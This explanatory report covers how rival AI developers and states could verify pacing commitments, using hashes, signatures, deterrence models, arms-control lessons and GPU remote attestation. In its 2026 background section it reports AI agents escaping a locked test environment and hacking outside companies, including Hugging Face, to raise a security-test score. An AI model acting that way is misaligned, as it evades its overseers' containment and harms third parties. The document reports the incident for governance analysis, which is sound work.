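# Verifiable commitments between rival AI developers: hardware, cryptographic proofs and the lessons of arms control

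## Why rival AI developers want promises they can check

A verifiable commitment is a promise that comes with a way for the other side to check, from evidence, that it is being kept. A promise that can't be checked this way is a pledge. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because the leading companies now talk openly of limiting how fast they build more capable systems, and none of them wants to hold back while a rival goes ahead. Most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. The American and Chinese governments have the same worry about each other.

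Because of how developers make AI models, most proposals for checking such promises focus on how many chips a developer has and what it runs on them.

### Training, inference and the machines behind them

A modern model's behaviour emerges from an automated process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than from code that programmers write line by line, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains in making the case for a halt. The numbers are called weights, and the process is called training. In the basic form of training, a computer shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, it gives the model tasks to attempt and rewards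 good results.

Inference is the use of the finished model. When a user types a question, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer, without changing the weights.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs most of those on the market. Developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, buildings with their own large power supply, cooling and fast internal cables. Any job run on these chips is called a workload. The party that runs the computers and makes a claim about them is the prover, and the party that wants the claim checked is the verifier.

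Verifiers care about computing because the chips needed to train a large model are relatively easy to count. Engineers estimate the calculations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text (tokens) the model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take about 870,000 days, so 20,000 such chips would take about six weeks. That many chips cost a great deal of money, draw as much power as a town, and come from a handful of manufacturers who know how many they sold. Research ideas and datasets are much harder to count, because people can share ideas in conversation and carry data across a border on a disk.

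Computing is still an imperfect thing to measure. Better methods get the same result from fewer calculations, so a cap on computing may become less restrictive from one year to the next. The development that most alarms the companies is AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. Part of that work is inference, in which copies of a finished model write code and plan experiments, and a verifier who looked only for large training runs would miss it.

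Developers also need to keep their models' weights secret. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it, so no company will hand its weights to a competitor to prove that it kept a promise. Most technical work on verification is therefore about how to prove something about a workload while revealing very little else.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Nearly all of these schemes use two ordinary tools of computer security. One is the hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3 and bears no visible relation to the first. The same input always gives the same hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file except by guessing.

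A hash commitment uses a hash to fix a record now and reveal it later. Suppose a company writes in its log that a workload used 1,000 chips for three days. It adds a string of random characters to the entry, so that no one can find it by trying likely sentences, and sends a rival the hash. The rival learns nothing about the job. Six months later, an auditor asks for the log entry, computes its hash, and compares it with the one the rival received. If the company has changed 1,000 to 100, the two hashes will not match.

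The other tool is the digital signature, which shows who issued a record. The company has two matching keys, which are very long numbers, and it keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the log entry, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The company cannot plausibly deny signing the entry later unless it can show that someone stole the key.

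It is harder to show that a record is true than to show that it is unaltered. Neither hashing nor signing proves that the log was true on Monday, because a company can hash and sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

### How the question became practical in 2026

In the summer of 2026, talk of slowing AI development spread from the industry's critics to its own staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment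 and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a security test.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their only request was that Washington support joint work with other countries on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that society may need the option to buy time. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing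 down together do not exist.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved a first-day copy of the list of signatories. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total later passed 1,300. The named signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, but thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing. thezvi also quotes an early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers think than of opinion across the workforce.

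Comments on the letter show an explicit wish for verification. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signer, wrote that the world needs the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" even if it never uses it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. The think tank IFP examined the letter's argument and cautiously supported some preparation. It found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less clarity about how far that would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger.

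In September Amodei went further than the letter had. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do with more ability. By pacing he meant taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, and he said expressly that he did not mean a halt to training. The essay sets out three steps:

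1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

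OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first step a great idea and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). On the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest. The speed limit would also require the most intrusive checking, because the work it restrains happens inside a developer's data centres long before there is a product to test.

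The accord the companies actually signed that month committed them to much less. On 29 September, President Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Its first points, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, commit each company to monitor its own models for dangerous abilities and to empower an internal team to make sure the controls work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but press accounts mention no penalty for breaking it and no requirement that signatories show one another anything.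 The outside evaluators make it a little more than a pledge, but it still works like one between rivals. Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done.

### What stood in the way

Most accounts of why rival developers want verifiable promises put competition first. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but any company that holds back alone loses. Verification matters because it could let each company check whether the others are holding back too.

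Money also gives rivals a reason to doubt each other's promises. In the same week as the accord, Basu reports, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion, though it had put off its own listing on safety grounds. Every month of delay costs a company in that position a lot of money, and its rivals know this, so they have less reason to trust a promise they can't check.

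American antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look like a violation. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint, which relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. The plaintiffs reply that no waiver exists, and they treat his request as proof that the companies knew the risk. They also treat Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

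These are allegations, and lawyers disagree about the underlying question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already leaves room for safety cooperation or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance. The answer matters for verification because evidence that would satisfy a rival about a company's pace of work also reveals information about its future products, and competitors who exchange such information invite suspicion. Passing it through a government or an independent body may be safer than exchanging it directly.

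The last obstacle is China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Neither agreement sets a limit, so there is nothing yet for either side to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wanted Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing while keeping its controls on exports to China, and called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. By early December he was saying he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

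### Who should set the pace

Some critics think the companies should not be designing any of this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and will bend whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects monitors to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

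The criticism is strong against voluntary schemes such as the September accord. It is weaker against verification itself, since even a regulator with full legal powers would need a way to find out what a data centre had been running. But better verification tools would leave Karpf's question open, because someone still has to decide what the limit is and what happens to a company that breaks it.

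### Rival companies and rival states

The US government could enforce promises that OpenAI and Google make to each other. Both companies are subject to American law, and Congress could give an agency the power to demand records, send inspectors and impose fines. The companies could then rely on the agency instead of inspecting each other, provided they thought it competent and trusted it with trade secrets. Employees who saw cheating could report it, and courts could settle disputes about what the evidence meant.

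The United States and China have no such authority above them. Inspectors can enter a data centre in either country only if the host government lets them, and the host controls the building, the power supply and the staff. Each government has reason to suspect that the other's inspectors are spies. China also has reason to distrust checks built into the chips, because American companies design many of the best ones. A treaty between the two governments would still leave the problem of checking companies, because Washington could hardly assure Beijing about work inside OpenAI or Google that Washington itself had no means of seeing.

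## What makes a promise verifiable

A promise is verifiable if breaking it would produce evidence that the other side could obtain and that the promiser could not fake or withhold without being detected. "We will train our models carefully" fails this test because no observation would count against it. "We will train on no more than 10,000 chips before March" could pass, depending on who is checking. An auditor with access to the company's data centres may be able to verify it, but a rival who has only read about it in the newspaper cannot.

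A promise can be verifiable even if the evidence falls short of certainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, suggests that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence. It also considers parties that refuse to cooperate. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal hides a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

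A verifiable commitment differs from a contract, which is a promise that a court will enforce, whether or not anyone could easily detect a breach. Two governments can make a commitment that each is able to check, even with no court to enforce it. A hash commitment, despite its name, only fixes a record and is not a promise about future conduct. Baker and colleagues distinguish verification, which detects cheating, from enforcement power, which is the ability to stop or punish it. Nuclear diplomacy also separates the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and reports them, mainly to the UN Security Council, where states decide what to do.

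### What checking changes in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A scores more by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

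Verification does not change these scores. Even if A could watch B holding back, A would still do better by racing. Verification helps when the game is repeated, because each side can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Suppose the developers choose again every quarter, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races from then on. A developer that cheats and is caught after one quarter scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three quarters, against 9 for keeping the promise. Slow detection can remove most of this deterrent, since cheating would score 15 if the rival took all three quarters to notice.

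Some developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company whose leaders think the race is dangerous may prefer shared restraint to a lead, and race only because it expects its rival to. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. It quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, since China might carry on. If both parties prefer restraint, good evidence that the other is keeping its word would be enough, without any threat of punishment. But neither can see the other's preferences, so cautious parties have to assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

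Checking also does nothing about developers outside the agreement, who can race while the signatories watch each other.

### When cheating does not pay

The usual starting point for deciding how good detection has to be is a cryptography paper, *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010). It noted that designers of secure protocols had mostly planned for either an opponent who follows the rules but snoops or one who will do anything. Protection against the first takes little computation but is weak, while the stronger protection needed against the second often takes too much computation to be practical. The paper proposed a third kind of opponent, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects to get away with it. It suggested that this described many companies and governments, for which the embarrassment of exposure would be too damaging.

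The definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party follows a strategy that succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The bound includes p because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred can be caught only in that run.

Aumann and Lindell expected cheats to weigh the risk against the benefit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about checks between rival states, credits them with the condition in the form that AI researchers now use. Cheating does not pay when

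chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a developer gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty of 40 if caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25%, because the expected penalty then equals the gain. A verifier can therefore leave most of the work unexamined and still deter cheating. Repetition also raises the risk for the cheat. A developer that has to cheat twenty times, with a 5% risk of detection each time, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once if the checks are independent.

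Each input to this condition is open to doubt, however, including whether the cheat keeps the gain after exposure. The 25% figure assumes that it does. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the threshold drops to 20%. Aumann and Lindell make the same point with a bank robber, who has less to fear if he can keep the money after his arrest. An AI developer would often keep its gain, since a trained model still exists after a rival finds out about it.

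The size of the gain matters more than the chance of detection. If a secret training run could bring a decisive lead worth 100, a penalty of 40 would not deter a developer even if detection were certain. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue on similar grounds that penalties after the fact may come too late for AI, and they want chips that block a forbidden workload before it runs. This would combine verification with enforcement, and it would give whoever controls the blocking a great deal of power.

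The penalty is the least certain input, because someone has to impose it. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and retaliation in kind, and acknowledge that such measures hurt both sides. If the cheat sees only an even chance that anyone will impose the penalty, the expected penalty is 20, and detection must exceed 50% to deter cheating. If the chance is one in four, the expected penalty is 10 and no detection rate is high enough. A regulator could enforce the penalty between two American companies, but between Washington and Beijing the most likely penalty is a return to the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

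### Malfunction or cheating

A verifier must also be able to tell cheating from an honest fault. Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, the chance of accusing an honest party must be negligible, since otherwise every real cheat could blame a glitch. They don't accept a crashed computer as an excuse, because an honest party can save its progress to disk and start again.

It is reasonable to expect an honest prover to pass every check when a few machines are exchanging messages, but this is harder to maintain for a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. *A system overview* points out that a hash may fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If an honest prover submits 10,000 records a month and one in a thousand fails for innocent reasons, the verifier gets ten false alarms a month.

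A verifier who dismisses every apparent violation gives cheats an easy excuse. Treating every one as real will soon end the agreement, and until then it weakens deterrence, because honest parties can be punished too. In the example above, suppose an honest party runs a 10% risk of the penalty of 40. Cheating is then the worse choice only if it carries a risk above 35%.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models cyberwarfare in which a defender cannot be sure which of several attackers struck and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent one. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do. An AI agreement with many members would face a similar problem if inspectors found a secret data centre and could not tell whose it was.

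*A system overview* recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn how often it raises false alarms and why, and agreeing on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. In Baker and colleagues' sketch of the steps, the verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand a more intrusive check in one place, ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned, and finally impose a partial penalty. The investigations and closer checks would require an innocent prover to reveal more than it had originally agreed to, and possibly more than it safely can.

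### Openness and exposure

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give a general account of that difficulty. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could both be better off if they agreed to arm less. The standard explanation for why they seldom do is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open its territory to inspectors.

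Their own explanation is that a workable deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably come to light, but secure enough that inspections don't teach the inspecting side so much that the balance of power shifts. Yet the same visit often provides both evidence of compliance and militarily useful information. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles has also learned how to attack it. If inspections reveal too much of this information, every level of openness is either too little to reassure one side or too much for the safety of the other, and no deal is possible even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

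They work this out in a model in which one state may arm and the other monitors it. For a deal without inspectors, where the monitor relies on spies and satellites, the condition (leaving out the discount for future payoffs) is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which the monitor can use to reward good behaviour. G is how much more the cheat gets from succeeding than from being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4, and the monitor must detect at least one attempt in three. If its spies detect only one in five, a deal needs inspectors.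 Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they also improve the monitor's prospects in a fight and may tempt it to break the deal itself.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in great-power arming between the world wars and in the Cold War. Two of their model's assumptions fit AI poorly, which makes AI look like the harder case. The first is that monitoring never incriminates an innocent state, which rules out the malfunction problem by definition. The second is that a state that succeeds in arming is found out at once. A developer can keep a finished AI model for its own use, so monitoring might be the only way to catch a violation, and in the example the chance of detection needed would rise from a third to 40%.

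Anthropic has already run into the trade-off. In October it began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information, including facts about computing and training, is too sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers.

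A rival therefore gets METR's verdict and has to trust it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this would be a mistake because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An intermediary can ease the trade-off between openness and secrecy only for those who trust it.

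### Checking without looking

Most technical proposals try to replace the trusted person with trusted equipment. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the prover's weights, data and code go into a computer whose security both sides have confirmed. A program agreed in advance runs the tests and outputs only a small result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also consider zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a system meets a standard without revealing anything else about it, but in 2025 they judged that these proofs required too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI.

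If such tools work, the verifier can learn whether the prover complied without learning much else, which breaks the link on which Coe and Vaynman's argument depends. Coe and Vaynman found that rivals accepted inspections in the rare cases where the trade-off was mild, so making it milder would help a lot.

A sealed computer that reports only a pass or a fail would not remove the conflict between verification and secrecy. The verifier must trust the equipment to give true answers, and the prover must trust it not to leak. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in today's chips to be hackable. After an unexplained alarm, investigators will still want to see more than a pass or a fail. The computer can also test only the work it is given. To rule out a secret data centre, the verifier has to search for one, perhaps across a whole country, and the host will have the same reasons to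 object as states that have turned away weapons inspectors.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. They confine themselves to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. For that scale of work, the verifier has to establish that:

1. Declared work is as claimed: the prover really ran the workload that it reported.
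2. Declared work meets the rules, since an honest report may describe something the agreement forbids.
3. Known data centres are fully accounted for, with no large undeclared workload running on declared chips.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no scattered collection of chips that adds up to one.

If all four hold, every large workload complies. A cheat needs only one gap and will choose the widest, so the whole scheme is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part. A scheme whose parts have detection rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 10% catches about 10% of well-planned violations, far below the 25% in the earlier example. This estimate doesn't cover a cheat who spreads small violations across several parts. Baker and colleagues would use as many as six overlapping layers of checks to strengthen the weak spots.

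Some promises require less proof than others. A company can show that it ran a particular safety test without proving that it has no secret data centre. A promise not to do something on a large scale is much harder to verify, because the forbidden work could be happening anywhere.

### The case of the delayed training run

Anthropic made a promise of that demanding kind on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage from Amodei's essay. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

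Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that, according to the essay, more than 100 technical staff would move from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller-scale research would continue and make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

To a rival, this is a pledge. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one pretraining run and moved its chips to later-stage training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake, and a third pointed to the staff transfers as a sign of good faith. Transfers involve a sacrifice, so they are some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't easily confirm them either. The announcement also didn't visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic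 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have moved them.

OpenAI, or a Chinese developer, would first have to agree with Anthropic on how large a training run counts as pretraining the next model, since Anthropic is still doing research, some of which presumably involves training smaller models. Anthropic would then declare its large workloads for the period. Someone would have to compare each job with the definition, and the rival would need grounds to believe that a job logged as answering customers' requests was really doing that. The declared jobs would have to account for the chips' full working time, since an unreported run could otherwise fit in the gaps. Finally, the rival would need some assurance that Anthropic was not training elsewhere, for example on chips it had quietly rented. American cloud companies could give that assurance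 to an American regulator, but a Chinese developer would have less reason to believe them.

Complete evidence on all these points would show that no such run took place before January, but not that Anthropic had delayed one. A delay means that the run would otherwise have begun in November, and no instrument can measure what a company would otherwise have done. If Anthropic had given a rival a hash of its training schedule in October, an auditor could now confirm the schedule's contents, but not that anyone had meant to follow it. The evidence would also have to arrive during the delay, because an audit in March is little help to a rival deciding in December whether to slow down.

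A competitor who saw the logs would learn how Anthropic divides its chips between research and customers, which is close to the information the company declined to publish in October. METR's team could perhaps look at the logs instead. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" in a passage of the September essay that Gyges quotes. If METR confirmed the delay, the pledge would be verifiable only for those who trust METR.

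### A true claim that misses its aim

Even if the rival got everything it asked for and the claim held up, the delay might achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which six weeks without pretraining, while other research goes on, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The same modelling finds a larger effect from a measure that drew less attention, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. If Anthropic kept to that rule throughout a period of rapid automated progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the wait may achieve more than the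 delay. The wait is probably also harder to check, because a verifier would have to know what staff were using a finished model for.

Verification checks compliance with a technical rule, and somebody has to choose a rule that serves the promise's purpose. Baker and colleagues treat that choice as a separate, unsolved problem, because a limit on computing or on a test score may not capture what policymakers want to prevent. They suggest cautious thresholds that officials review regularly.

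OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they understood their models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for this. But they point out that later-stage training could keep making models more capable under the limit, perhaps enough to automate AI research, and that a company might find ways to meet the number without respecting its purpose. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods and storing them up, which would allow a burst of progress when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would prefer one that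 also restrained the build-up of unused methods.

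## Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

The sealed computer in Baker and colleagues' proposal is similar to a commercial technology called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from whoever owns the machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with TEEs, largely so that hospitals, banks and other organisations with sensitive records can rent computers from a cloud company without letting its staff read the data. The industry calls this confidential computing.

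Remote attestation is the part of a trusted execution environment that is useful to a verifier. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. A rival who could rely on such statements would learn what a machine had been set up to run without visiting the data centre or seeing the developer's weights.

### How the chip shuts out its owner

Cloud companies divide a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor creates and manages them, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything inside them. Confidential virtual machines prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor gives each confidential machine its own temporary key and uses it to encrypt whatever the machine writes to memory. The hypervisor can still start or stop the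 machine, but it never receives the key, so it can read only encrypted data.

Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) need a different arrangement because they can't compute on encrypted data. The GPU keeps the unencrypted data in a protected region of its own memory and blocks the rest of the server from reading it. When the system starts, the GPU and the confidential virtual machine establish shared secret keys. The virtual machine then encrypts data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way. Before anyone else can use the GPU, it deletes the keys and wipes the memory.

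To provide this protection, the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine holds the model and data before the GPU receives them, and it gives the GPU its instructions. A flaw in the processor's TEE therefore exposes the GPU's work as well.

### How attestation works

Isolation by itself is no help to a verifier, since a prover could run anything at all behind the wall. Suppose a developer says that a certain server is running a certain safety-testing program. Attestation lets the verifier check this in five steps:

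1. The verifier takes a copy of the approved program and computes its hash. This is the expected value.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this measuring the software.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs it with a private key. The random number shows that the report is new, so the prover can't send an old one.
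4. The verifier checks the signature, and then checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It does this by following a chain of certificates, each of which uses one key to vouch for the next, back to the chip maker's own key.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected value. If the developer has changed the program, they won't match.

The maker's key at the end of the chain is the root of trust, the thing a verifier must accept without further proof.

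Gu and colleagues followed the attestation process on an H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. At every start, the chip combines that secret with hashes of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, to make the key that signs its reports. Five certificates connect this key to Nvidia's. The verifier checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has withdrawn any of them, then reads the report, which has room for 64 measurements. It compares the measurements with a list of correct values that it downloads from another Nvidia server, and the GPU fails the check if any of them is wrong.

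The processor produces a separate report on the confidential virtual machine, signed with a key that can be traced to Intel or AMD. A verifier needs both this report and the GPU's, because unapproved software could be controlling a sound GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the two together before anyone sends secrets to the machine. A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the key only after the server passes.

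### What a valid report proves

A valid pair of attestation reports proves that genuine chips of a stated kind, with confidential mode on, loaded software with a stated hash, but only if the manufacturers' keys are secure and the isolation works. Someone verifying an AI developer's commitments would want to know more than this.

Nvidia's report covers the GPU's firmware and driver, which are much the same in every data centre. It doesn't identify the AI model or show whether the job is training or inference. The processor's report covers the software that the virtual machine started with, which may not include the AI program either. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds that an administrator with enough privileges may be able to enter a confidential virtual machine after it passes its check. The system it describes also measures the AI program, and gives the decryption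 keys only to a program that passes.

A matching hash doesn't show that the software is harmless, so someone has to read the source code, check that it complies with the agreement, and confirm that building it produces the expected hash. Even then, an approved training program could train a forbidden model if it takes its data and settings from outside the measured software. A verifier who wants to check the data needs a hash of it too.

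An attestation report also shows a machine's state only at the moment the report is made. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, although its release notes recommend that customers repeat it regularly (Nvidia, 2025). If the reports stop, the verifier again has the problem of telling a malfunction from a deliberate shutdown, because a server's owner can always cut the power and call it an outage.

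The main limitation is that a report covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could run a thousand servers that pass every check and a thousand more that are never checked. Of the four claims that a verifier has to establish, attestation helps with the first, that declared work is as claimed, and to some extent with the second, that the work meets the rules. It could also help to account for the chips in a known data centre if the verifier demanded a report from each one, but the verifier would need a complete list of those chips from another source.

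Confidential mode removes some evidence that a verifier could use. GPUs contain counters that record how many operations they perform, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to adapt them to measure how much computing a developer has used. Nvidia switches such counters off in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing, according to its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A verifier who wanted to use both attestation and such counters would need Nvidia to change the design.

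### A safety test that neither side can see

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example built at the University of Cambridge. It is meant for testing a model when the developer won't give the auditor its weights and the auditor won't give the developer the test questions, which the developer could use to prepare the model. Users also need to know that the model answering them is the one that passed.

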